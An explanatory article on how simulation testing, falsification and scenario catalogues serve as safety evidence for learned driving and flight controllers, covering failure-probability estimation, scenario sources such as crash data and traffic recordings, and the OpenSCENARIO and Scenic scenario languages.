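# Simulation testing and falsification as safety evidence for learned driving and flight controllers

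## Learned controllers, simulators and the questions testing can answer

Simulation testing means running driving or flight software in a computer model of the vehicle's surroundings and checking whether the vehicle breaks a safety requirement. Falsification is a form of simulation testing in which a program searches for conditions that make the vehicle fail. Both matter most for software that learns its behaviour from data, because engineers have few other ways to find out how it will behave before it is used in public. Developers offer the results to regulators as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the model matches the world and on which question the test was designed to answer.

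### Learned controllers

A learned controller is software that chooses a vehicle's actions and gets all or a decisive part of its behaviour from data or trial and error. In February 2026, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running software from the British startup Wayve drove through heavy London traffic, avoiding jaywalkers and cyclists and getting past roadwork, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Many cars like this use an end-to-end network, a single neural network that turns sensor data into a driving plan. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a paper on training such networks, describes a network that, at each time step, receives camera images, the car's position and speed, and a navigation instruction such as a GPS target point. The network returns a path, as a row of evenly spaced points, and a schedule for the car's progress along it.

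Engineers train the network on an expert driver's actions, without writing a rule for cyclists. They first show it what the expert did in the situations the expert encountered. A network trained only on these examples hasn't seen how to recover from its own mistakes, so in a second stage, called DAgger, the network drives and the engineers collect the expert's corrections in the situations it reaches.

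*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) places the industry's shift to end-to-end models in 2024–2025, when networks trained on fleet-wide data had begun to outperform older systems made of separate programs run in sequence. Some companies have shifted only partly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has added end-to-end models while keeping more conventional software and mapping, according to IoT Insider.

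In aviation the learned part is often smaller. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that finds the runway during an autonomous landing. The network takes images from a forward-facing camera and returns the positions of the runway's corners and a box around the runway, which the landing system can use to work out where the aircraft is. A critical part of the landing system is therefore learned, even though the network doesn't move the control surfaces.

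Reading the code of either system would reveal little about how it behaves. In a conventional program, an engineer can look for the line that makes the car brake at a red light. A neural network's code only multiplies the inputs by some numbers, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats. Training sets those numbers, called weights, and a large network has millions or billions of them. The same code can drive well or badly depending on their values. Wayve regards learned behaviour as an advantage because hand-written rules can fail in situations that programmers did not foresee. According to IoT Insider, other companies respond that the more a vehicle learns, the harder it becomes to establish why it made a particular decision.

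Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that researchers have proved properties of small networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions of weights are generally too large for these techniques. Proving a requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" also takes a mathematical model of both the car and the pedestrians. Testers therefore usually treat the system as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing its outputs without using its internals.

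### The test loop

A black-box test has a system under test, a simulated environment, a set of disturbances, and a rule for deciding when a run has failed. A disturbance is anything the tester varies in the simulated world, such as sensor noise, the weather or another driver's braking.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, built an example small enough to follow step by step. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty road, while a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.4 metres per second. This is a scenario, a described course of events around the vehicle, with some values fixed and others left open for the test program to vary. At each time step:

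1. The test program picks the disturbances, which are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian and passes the faulty measurements through a smoothing filter to the driving software.
3. The driving software speeds up or brakes, and the simulator moves the car.
4. The simulator checks whether car and pedestrian have collided. If they have, the run has failed. If not, the loop goes round again until time runs out.

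The driving software in this example was a hand-written car-following rule, which Koren and colleagues adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead. A tester could replace this rule with a neural network without changing the rest of the loop.

In the notation of Corso and colleagues, $\mathbf{x} = [x_1, \ldots, x_T]$ is the sequence of disturbances in a run. With the system and the simulator fixed, $\mathbf{x}$ determines the sequence of states $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The run fails when $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$, where $\psi$ is the safety requirement. If $\mathbf{x}$ contains all the randomness in the run, replaying it reproduces the failure, which helps whoever has to repair the software.

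The rule that defines a failure needs careful thought. For aircraft, Corso and colleagues give one such rule: two planes must never be closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A single run can refute a requirement that some bad event never happens, such as this one. In tests at a pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues counted any collision as a failure. From some starting positions, their search returned crashes in which the pedestrian walked into the car, which gave the designer nothing to fix. Counting only collisions the car was responsible for would have been more useful, but that requires a formal account of blame on the road.

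Some tests also need a disturbance model, $p(\mathbf{x})$, which gives the probability of each sequence of disturbances. Experts can specify this model by hand or fit it to recorded data. In the crossing example, the model was a bell curve centred on zero acceleration, so the average pedestrian keeps a constant velocity. Real pedestrians react to the car, but Koren and colleagues left a more realistic model to future work.

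### Three validation tasks

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that a tester can set in this loop. Falsification asks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

It needs no disturbance model. Most-likely failure analysis does need one, because it asks for the failing run to which the model gives the highest probability:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}}\ p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

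Failure probability estimation asks what share of runs would fail if the disturbances followed the model. The answer adds up the probability of every sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_{F} p(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x},$$

where $F$ is the set of all such sequences.

In the pedestrian crossing example, the questions have different answers. Koren and colleagues first started the pedestrian two metres from the middle of the lane. One search method found a crash in which the pedestrian nearly stops and then turns hard into the car. This completes the falsification task because it shows that a collision exists. A second method found a smoother path into the car. That path takes less acceleration, so it is more probable under the model and a better answer to the question about the most likely failure. It is still a strange event, because the pedestrian veers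 towards a moving car.

They then moved the start back to four metres. Falsification again finds a collision, but the most likely failure is now quite different, because the pedestrian does almost nothing unusual and just keeps walking. The driving rule ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road, so the car has very little time to brake. This failure is the car's fault, and making the software take account of people beyond the kerb could fix it.

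Neither crash gives the failure probability, and Koren and colleagues did not estimate it. It is probably much higher from four metres, where ordinary walking leads to a collision, than from two. But the probability of the most likely failing run is a poor guide to the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most likely failing run at some crossing has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and that 400 other failing runs each have a probability of 1 in 200,000. The total failure probability is then about 1 in 500, some 200 times that of the most likely run. Search methods are poorly suited to detecting this difference. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticizes falsification for tending to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored.

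The opposite mistake is to treat the share of runs that fail in a search as a failure rate. Moss and colleagues carried out all three tasks on the runway detector, using images from the flight simulator X-Plane. Their method steers runs towards likely failures, and the network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, or 57%. The estimated failure probability was 0.0058, about one hundredth of that. If they had drawn the 999 runs at random from their disturbance model, they would have expected about six failures. The most likely failure they found had a probability density of 0.02, which is useful only for ranking failures by likelihood.

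The 0.0058 is the probability that the network misses the runway in a single image, not the probability of a crash. Only the angle of approach and the distance to the runway varied, and Moss and colleagues chose the probability distributions for both (an angle of about 3 degrees, give or take half a degree, and shorter distances more likely than longer ones). They warn that the figure depends largely on that choice, and recommend fitting the distributions to recorded flights.

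### Why road mileage is too slow

Simulation would be less important if developers could simply drive until they had enough evidence. A short calculation gives the cost. Suppose a system goes through $n$ independent trials and fails each with probability $p$. The chance of no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. Now look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record has only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

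For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, which leaves

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure probability were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have exceeded 95%. So $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true value may be far lower. For 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a given side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

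In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to cars, with each mile as a trial. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer needs

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A larger fleet cuts the years but not the miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 with no deaths, and by the same rule that record could only exclude death rates above roughly 230 per 100 million miles, some 200 times the human figure.

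Stronger claims cost much more, and claims about milder harms much less. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
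| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Driving can therefore answer questions about crashes long before it can answer questions about deaths. Thomas (2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*) added in a mailing-list exchange about the report that the test fleet must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison. This requirement is restrictive because most driverless cars have an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the system is meant to work. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark covers all American driving, but a robotaxi that stays on one city's streets in fair weather should be compared with the human death rate for those streets in that weather. New software raises a similar difficulty, since miles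 driven by last year's network count as evidence for this year's only if someone can argue that the change did not make the system less safe.

One objection is that the calculation starts from total ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the same mailing list, calls it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the developers' existing confidence, since nobody would build such a vehicle without abundant precautions. This seems right, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence before it. Simulation is one of the main possible sources of that earlier confidence.

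Simulated miles endanger nobody, and many computers can produce them at once. The $3/n$ rule applies to them if the tester draws the runs independently from the disturbance model, and the bound then holds for the simulated world. The rule does not apply to a falsification search that finds no failure, because such a search often chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent trials. In an article on these methods, Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident anyone can be in a system's safety when a search has found no failure.

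Developers combine such results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument can include a failure probability estimated in simulation, but the developer must also justify trusting the simulator, the disturbance model and the failure rule used to estimate it.

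## How catalogues of driving scenarios are built

A simulator can run only the situations that someone has specified. Koren and colleagues chose their pedestrian crossing themselves, which is enough to demonstrate a method, but the developer of a car for public roads has to say which situations the car will meet and why the list is long enough. Developers therefore build scenario catalogues from crash records, recordings of ordinary traffic and expert judgement. Each source misses some hazards, and tests based on the catalogue will miss any hazards it omits.

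### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Experts looking for hazards need scenarios described in plain language that they can discuss, while a simulator needs a numerical value for every parameter. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of scenario to meet both needs. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range of values, sometimes with a probability distribution or a condition linking two parameters. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter.

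In a cut-in, an automated car keeps its lane on a motorway while a slower car signals and moves from the next lane into the space ahead. This one-sentence description is the functional scenario. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) contains a sample catalogue entry for this manoeuvre. The table gives the entry's ranges and one concrete scenario chosen from them as an illustration.

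| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 40 to 130 km/h, in steps of 10 | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40 to 130 km/h, in steps of 10 | 80 km/h |
| Time to collision | 1 to 3 s, in steps of 1 | 2 s |
| Duration of the lane change | 1 to 5 s, in steps of 1 | 3 s |
| Other car's acceleration while changing lane | −9 to 9 m/s², in steps of 1 | 0 m/s² |

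Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. Here the cars close at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, so 2 seconds means a gap of about 11 metres.

The automated car is faster in 45 of the 100 possible pairs of speeds. Combined with the values of the other three parameters, these pairs give 45 × 3 × 5 × 19 = 12,825 concrete scenarios from one sentence. Halving the step sizes would multiply that number many times, and continuous ranges would allow infinitely many scenarios.

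*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that even a concrete scenario doesn't specify how the vehicle under test behaves, so the outcome remains hypothetical. To turn the scenario into a test case, Menzel and colleagues add the behaviour that the tester expects. Under the Japanese framework, the system should avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The framework models this driver with a delay of 0.75 seconds between perceiving the hazard and slowing down, followed by braking that builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g.

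In the example above, such a driver would close about 7.8 metres of the gap before matching the other car's speed. The remaining 3.4 metres or so allow about 0.6 seconds for noticing that the other car is changing lane and not just drifting. If the driver notices in that time, the crash is avoidable, and a system that hits the other car would fall short of the framework's standard. With a time to collision of 1 second, the gap is only 5.6 metres. The model driver would crash as well, so the framework would require the system only to reduce the harm. The most informative concrete scenarios lie near the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes, and the framework suggests using that boundary to choose them.

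*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete scenario", one at the trajectory level and one at the attribute level. The five numbers in the table are attributes. They don't specify how sharply the other driver steers at the start of the lane change, so two simulators could produce slightly different motions from the same entry.

### Six layers of a scene

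A cut-in also happens in a particular place, on a certain road surface and in certain weather. The German research project PEGASUS developed a six-layer model to keep engineers from forgetting these details when they describe a motorway scene. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) revised it for cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*.

| Layer | Contents in the revised model | Examples |
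|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs, potholes |
| 2 | Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, covered markings |
| 4 | Dynamic objects | Cars, pedestrians, animals, a rolling ball |
| 5 | Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, low sun, an icy surface |
| 6 | Digital information | Messages between vehicles, the state of a traffic light |

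*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) summarizes the motorway version, in which layer 2 contained only signs and other traffic infrastructure. Cities have far more objects beside the road, so Scholtes and colleagues moved the signs into layer 1 and used layer 2 for those objects.

The same object can belong to different layers depending on how it behaves in the scenario. A standing tree belongs to layer 2. While it falls, it has a trajectory and belongs to layer 4, and if it lies across the road for the whole scenario, it belongs to layer 3. Sorting objects this way lets a tester keep the first three layers fixed and vary the traffic on top of them, or leave out layers that don't matter. For example, a tester can leave out buildings and rain for software that only plans the car's path, but not for software that interprets camera images.

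The model covers only what an outside observer could measure. It includes fog in layer 5, but leaves out whether the fog hides a cyclist from a particular car and what other drivers intend. Anyone testing a learned perception system therefore has to work out what the sensors would receive in each scene.

### Crash databases

Developers can find dangerous situations in crash records. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa's 2007 report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research*, sorts American crashes into 37 types by what the vehicles were doing and what went wrong immediately before the impact. The types cover about 5.9 million police-reported crashes that involved at least one car or other light vehicle. The report gives each type's frequency, economic cost, driving conditions and contributing factors. A developer can use each type as a functional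 scenario, take parameters from the recorded circumstances and start with the types that cause the most harm. Developers can do the same with the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), which has its own classification codes.

The advantage of this source over the others is that every entry describes a real crash. But the American figures leave out crashes that nobody reported to the police, and near misses leave no crash record. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre, that the people involved in fatal crashes don't represent the average competent and careful driver. Fatal-crash data therefore give a distorted picture of the driving that an automated car should match.

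The bigger problem for learned controllers is that almost all of these crashes involve human mistakes. The Japanese framework describes a machine error that can occur when a motorcycle rides beside a lorry. The lorry's strong radar reflection can mask the motorcycle's weak one, so the radar detects only the lorry. A human driver may also overlook the motorcycle, but for other reasons and in other situations, so counts of human crashes are of little use for estimating how often an automated car will get into trouble this way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) seems to recognize this limit. Its survey of crash classifications, *Road vehicles — Pre-crash classification systems* (2025), excludes test scenarios for automated driving from its scope.

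### Recordings of ordinary traffic

Recordings of everyday driving include the near misses, and they also show how often a situation occurs without harm. Turning them into scenarios takes several steps, which the Japanese framework sets out for the motorway cut-in:

1. Fixed cameras and instrumented cars record traffic. Software converts each vehicle's track into positions along and across the road, so that a bend looks like a straight.
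2. A filter searches the tracks for cut-ins. The other car must be slower than the car behind it and within 100 metres, with no vehicle between them. It must cross from the adjacent lane, and its sideways speed must rise steadily from zero and then return to zero.
3. For each event, the software stores both cars' speeds and the gap at the start, plus the highest sideways speed.
4. Analysts fit probability distributions to these values. In the Japanese data, the speed difference depended on the gap and on the speed of the car behind, so the analysts fitted speed difference and gap together. Sideways speed was nearly unrelated to the rest, and they treated it as independent.
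5. The analysts multiply the probabilities and keep every combination above a threshold. These combinations are the "reasonably foreseeable" cut-ins, and their limits become the ranges of the logical scenario.

*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers compare an event from a test drive with existing logical scenarios and create a new one if none matches. A program can also cluster similar events without a predefined filter. *The ConScenD Dataset* instead starts from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping and extracts matching concrete scenarios from highD, a collection of motorway recordings.

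The filter's conditions define what counts as a cut-in, and they exclude some awkward cases. If a driver starts to move over, hesitates and then continues, the manoeuvre may fail the condition on sideways speed. The filter also drops a car that overtakes, pulls in and brakes hard, because that car is faster than the car behind when it crosses the line. Other filters may catch these events, but someone has to write those filters first.

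The threshold also excludes combinations considered too rare to be worth testing, and the Japanese framework says that the choice of threshold should reflect what society accepts. But a rare combination of small gap and high closing speed may be the one that causes a crash. Its estimated probability depends on a curve fitted mostly to harmless events, so an error in the fitted distribution can cause it to be wrongly included or excluded.

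Trajectories also leave out causes. The Japanese framework criticizes public driving data for consisting mainly of images and trajectories, with little information about why a sensor misread a scene or a vehicle lost grip. If low sun blinds a car's camera and the car swerves on an empty road, the trajectory shows only the swerve.

### Expert analysis

Experts can describe a hazard before anyone has encountered it. In a conventional hazard analysis, they combine operating situations with possible system malfunctions, then rate each combination by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm could be, and whether the people involved could still control the outcome. Menzel and colleagues recommend a fixed vocabulary for this work because experts from different fields describe the same situation in different levels of detail. A fixed vocabulary also lets a program combine the terms. They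 cite an analysis of a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The vehicle's job was so limited that engineers could examine every combination of scene elements together with descriptions of functional failures.

ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) sets out a longer procedure for automated driving on motorways. The developer first sets the safety objectives that the tests should demonstrate. The developer then defines the relevant scenario space, meaning the situations that could arise where the system will operate, and searches it for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Any scenario with at least one risk factor is a critical scenario and goes into the catalogue. The developer then derives a set of test scenarios that covers the space, fixes their parameters, and assigns each one to a simulator, a test track or another platform.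 The last steps are to run the tests and evaluate the results.

One of the standard's annexes describes how to find risk factors from physics, and the Japanese framework develops the same idea in detail. It divides driving into perceiving, deciding and operating the vehicle, and analysts identify what could disturb each task. "Rain" is too vague, so they have to specify that raindrops weaken a sensor's signal and that water reduces the tyres' grip. For the deciding task, they combined four kinds of road section with the automated car's manoeuvre and the manoeuvres of a nearby vehicle. Removing impossible combinations left a table of 58 functional scenarios, in which the motorway cut-in is number 4.

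A table like this helps its makers avoid overlooking scenarios, but only within the categories they thought of. The 58 scenarios cover two interacting vehicles, sometimes with a third, and need extensions for motorcycles, pedestrians and longer chains of events. The makers also left out some hazards on purpose. For example, a lorry whose load looks likely to fall is outside the test scope because, under the framework, anticipating such trouble is a matter for competition between manufacturers.

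The scenario-based analysis in ISO 34502 covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leaves out faults specific to one implementation. This gap matters more for learned controllers. ISO's own example of an omitted fault is a machine learning algorithm that fails to classify a detected object correctly. The omission is reasonable because many manufacturers and regulators can use a catalogue that doesn't depend on any one system. ISO assigns the omitted faults to a separate analysis that starts from the system itself. A developer who tests a neural network only against the shared catalogue therefore skips the analysis most likely to reveal the network's own weaknesses.

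### Catalogues that combine the sources

Since the sources have different gaps, catalogue builders use them to correct each other. The Japanese industry takes the structure of its catalogue from expert analysis and the parameter ranges from recordings, then uses crash data to check for omissions. For example, under Japan's road design rules, the minimum curve radius for the scenarios would have been 380 metres, but digital maps of the motorways around Tokyo showed many curves with a radius below 100 metres, so the experts' figure had to change.

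The checks against crash data gave very different results:

| Crash data | What the comparison counted | Share that fitted the 58 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| German motorways (GIDAS) | 7,567 crashes | 90% |
| US typology, motorway types only | 16 crash types | 6 of 16 |
| Japan, crashes between vehicles, 2018–2019 | About 1 million crash scenes | 99.89% |

Most of the German crashes that did not fit involved illegal behaviour, such as driving the wrong way, or obstacles and animals on the road. Another 49 crashes, about 0.6%, involved road features that the Japanese design rules don't contain. The American result looks much worse partly because it counts types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. According to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, the ten missing types mainly involve illegal behaviour or events that no car could prevent. An automated car could still encounter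 a wrong-way driver, even if it may not be at fault for the crash.

The comparison behind the 99.89% figure sorted the other vehicle's behaviour into going straight, changing lane, turning or "other", and counted only the scenes marked "other" as uncovered. The first three categories are so broad that nearly any collision between two vehicles will fit one of them, so the high figure is unsurprising. It shows that the table has a category for almost every recorded crash between vehicles, but not that anyone has tested the speeds and gaps at which those crashes happened.

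Other catalogues grow by collecting scenarios from many contributors. The University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI opened one of these, Safety Pool, to outside users in 2022. *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023) reports that it held more than 250,000 scenarios and had enrolled more than 500 organizations by early 2023. Contributors earn credits that give them access to more scenarios. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Safety Pool scores each contribution for its validity and for how much it differs from the others. The second score matters because a large catalogue can have little variety. Twenty logical scenarios the size of the cut-in above would yield more than 250,000 concrete ones but describe only twenty kinds of event.

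Building catalogues by hand is slow, and some current work aims to automate it. Perez and Zhang (2025) presented SYNERGIES, a €20 million project with EU funding that runs until May 2027 and includes generating scenarios from raw recordings.

### A hazard that no source contains

In a hypothetical case, a lorry carries a row of new traffic lights to a building site, and the neural network in the car behind misclassifies them as working signals. The car then brakes hard on an open road.

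Crash records are unlikely to include a car stopping for traffic lights carried on the back of a lorry, since human drivers don't make that mistake. A traffic recording may well contain such a lorry, but the trajectories extracted from it show only another vehicle travelling ahead at a steady speed. Experts who follow the scenario-based part of ISO 34502 would probably miss the case too, because the sensors work perfectly and the mistake is in the classification.

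The six-layer model can describe a lorry carrying traffic lights. Installed traffic lights belong to layer 1, and the lorry's are cargo on a moving object in layer 4, but nobody had a reason to write that description down. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend generating scenarios by combining descriptors, the individual terms for roads, manoeuvres and events, and keeping even implausible results in the risk analysis. This would produce the lorry only if someone had already listed "cargo that looks like traffic equipment" as a descriptor. Similarly, a falsification search can find a fatal combination of speed, gap and road curvature that no expert would have guessed, but it can't add an object the simulator doesn't contain.

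Engineers have the best chance of finding this hazard in advance if they start from the system being tested. An engineer who asks which objects the network confuses with traffic lights, and where else real traffic lights might appear, could think of such a lorry without having seen one. This requires knowledge of the particular network, which a shared catalogue omits by design.

Otherwise, developers learn of the hazard when a car meets it. Ciuffo and colleagues say the developer should then add a descriptor if the existing ones can't express the event, or widen the expected range if a value lies outside it. Combining the new descriptor with the old ones gives further scenarios, such as the same lorry at night or stopped at a junction. Under the Japanese framework, developers should likewise collect events that were unforeseeable but preventable and use them to improve the system. The framework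 excludes these events from the safety evaluation, however, so a car can pass every test in the catalogue and still brake for the lorry. Statistical methods can estimate how many types of scenario remain unseen, but they don't identify those scenarios, so testers can't simulate them.

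## Languages for writing test scenarios

Every scenario in a catalogue has to be written as a file before a simulator can run it, and a name such as "cut-in" is too vague for that. Developers could truthfully report that they had tested cut-ins after running either of two quite different scenarios. In the Japanese catalogue, the car that pulls in must be slower than the car behind it. In *11.1 Cut-in*, an example from ASAM, the standards body for automotive test and simulation formats, a car at 110 km/h overtakes the automated car, which is driving at 100 km/h, and pulls in ahead of it.

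A machine-readable file removes this ambiguity because it records the speeds, distances and order of events. A developer can also rerun the file after changing the driving software, and a supplier or regulator with a different simulator can try the same test.

### OpenSCENARIO XML and OpenDRIVE

OpenSCENARIO XML is a file format for precisely specified manoeuvres. ASAM (2026) released the current version, 1.4.0, in May. The main part of a file is a storyboard, which contains stories. Each story contains acts, and each act contains groups of manoeuvres for one or more road users. A manoeuvre consists of events, and an event sets off actions, such as a change of speed or lane.

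A trigger starts an act or event when its condition is met, for example when the distance between two cars falls below 15 metres. Scenario writers can require a "rising edge", which means that the condition has to change from false to true. ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers* explains that a condition that is true from the start doesn't fire such a trigger. If a cut-in depends on this trigger and the cars begin the run 14 metres apart, the other car may never change lane, and the automated car can then pass the test without facing a cut-in.

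The road usually comes from a separate file in ASAM's OpenDRIVE format, whose current version, 1.9.0, also dates from May 2026. According to ASAM (2026), each road has a reference line, and the format attaches lanes, elevation, markings and signals to it. Trees and buildings need additional 3D files. In the six-layer model, OpenDRIVE describes most of layer 1, and OpenSCENARIO adds the moving objects of layer 4 and the weather of layer 5. The May releases of both formats added temporary lanes for roadworks, which belong to layer 3.

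An OpenSCENARIO file identifies a lane by its number in the road file, so repeating a test requires the right versions of both files.

### OpenSCENARIO DSL

OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language) is a programming language for large test campaigns. It started as version 2 of OpenSCENARIO, but its files were incompatible with version 1, so ASAM split the two into separate standards. ASAM (2026) released the current version of the DSL, 2.2.0, in March.

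In the DSL, the author writes constraints that a scenario must satisfy, and a software tool looks for values that meet them, so one description can produce many concrete scenarios. The author can also combine short scenarios into a longer one by running them in sequence, such as a cut-in followed by hard braking, or in parallel.

The DSL can also record which cases the tests have exercised. ASAM's *7.5 Coverage*, a chapter from version 2.1.0, gives this example for the automated car's speed at the start of a lane change:

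`cover(speed1, unit: kph, range: [10..130], every: 10)`

The statement divides the speeds into 12 intervals, called buckets, and counts the runs in each. The author can set a target, such as five runs per bucket, or combine several quantities to see which combinations occurred. If the runs fill three of five buckets, coverage is 60%. But the specification doesn't standardize how tools calculate this grade, so two tools could report different percentages for the same runs.

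The DSL also has no built-in probability distributions for parameters, as ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) acknowledges. For example, a range of 70 to 90 km/h permits every speed between those limits but doesn't specify how often each should occur. Users can call an external program that supplies the distributions. Without one, a DSL file can't serve as the disturbance model for estimating a failure probability, because the share of failing runs would depend on how the tool chooses values.

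### Scenic

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) presented Scenic, a probabilistic programming language, in which a variable can stand for a random choice. They have used it on a Boeing aircraft navigation system and on the Apollo driving software, which they tested both in simulation and on a test track.

A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and behaviours. A scene gives the position, heading and other properties of every object at the start of a run. The behaviours form a policy, a function that takes the history of the run so far and returns each road user's next action. The simulator calculates how those actions affect the vehicles.

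The following program describes the motorway cut-in for a country that drives on the right. It uses the syntax from *Dynamic Scenarios*, a tutorial for the Scenic language. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

```
 1  param map = localPath('motorway.xodr')
 2  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 3  behavior CutIn(speed, trigger):
 4      do FollowLaneBehavior(speed) until (distance from self to ego) < trigger
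 5      do LaneChangeBehavior(ego.laneSection, target_speed=speed)
 6      do FollowLaneBehavior(speed)
 7  lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
 8  ego = new Car on lane.centerline, with speed 27.8,
        with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(27.8)
 9  spot = new OrientedPoint following roadDirection from ego for Range(30, 50)
10  slow = Range(20, 25)
11  other = new Car right of spot by 2.5, with speed slow,
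        with behavior CutIn(slow, Range(12, 20))
12  require other.laneGroup is ego.laneGroup
13  terminate after 30 seconds
```

- Line 1 loads an OpenDRIVE road file.
- Line 2 loads Scenic's general driving library, which works with several simulators.
- Line 3 names a new behaviour with two settings, a speed and a trigger distance.
- Line 4 keeps the other car in its lane until it is closer to the automated car, named `ego`, than the trigger distance.
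- Line 5 moves it into the automated car's lane.
- Line 6 keeps it there at the same speed.
- Line 7 picks a lane from the map, with equal probability for each.
- Line 8 puts the automated car at a random point on the centre of that lane, at 100 km/h. The simple lane-following behaviour is a stand-in for the system under test.
- Line 9 marks a point 30 to 50 metres further along the road.
- Line 10 picks the other car's speed, between 72 and 90 km/h.
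- Line 11 puts the other car to the right of the marked point, roughly in the middle of the next lane, and picks a trigger distance.
- Line 12 rejects the scene unless both cars are in the same group of parallel lanes.
- Line 13 ends the run.

The distance in line 4 runs between the centres of the cars. For cars 4.5 metres long in lanes 3.5 metres apart, the 11-metre gap of the earlier cut-in example corresponds to a trigger distance of

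$$\sqrt{(11.1 + 4.5)^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 16 \text{ metres}.$$

Line 12 works through rejection sampling. Scenic draws all the random values, checks the requirements, and discards the scene and draws again if any requirement fails. If $p(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ before the check and $R$ is the set of scenes that pass, the final distribution is

$$p(x \mid R) = \frac{p(x)}{P(R)} \ \text{ for } x \in R, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

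On a straight motorway with three lanes each way, the requirement fails whenever line 7 picks a rightmost lane, because the other car would be on the hard shoulder. Scenic therefore rejects a third of the draws, so it needs $1/P(R) = 1.5$ draws per scene on average. Stricter requirements take longer, and an impossible one would keep the sampler running forever unless the number of draws were limited. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds.

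A scenario can also include a soft requirement, such as `require[0.9]`, which must hold with a probability of at least 90%. According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, Scenic sets whether to enforce the condition before drawing a scene and keeps that setting through all rejections. If this were reset after each rejection, scenes drawn without the condition would be accepted more easily, and the share that satisfied it could fall far below 90%.

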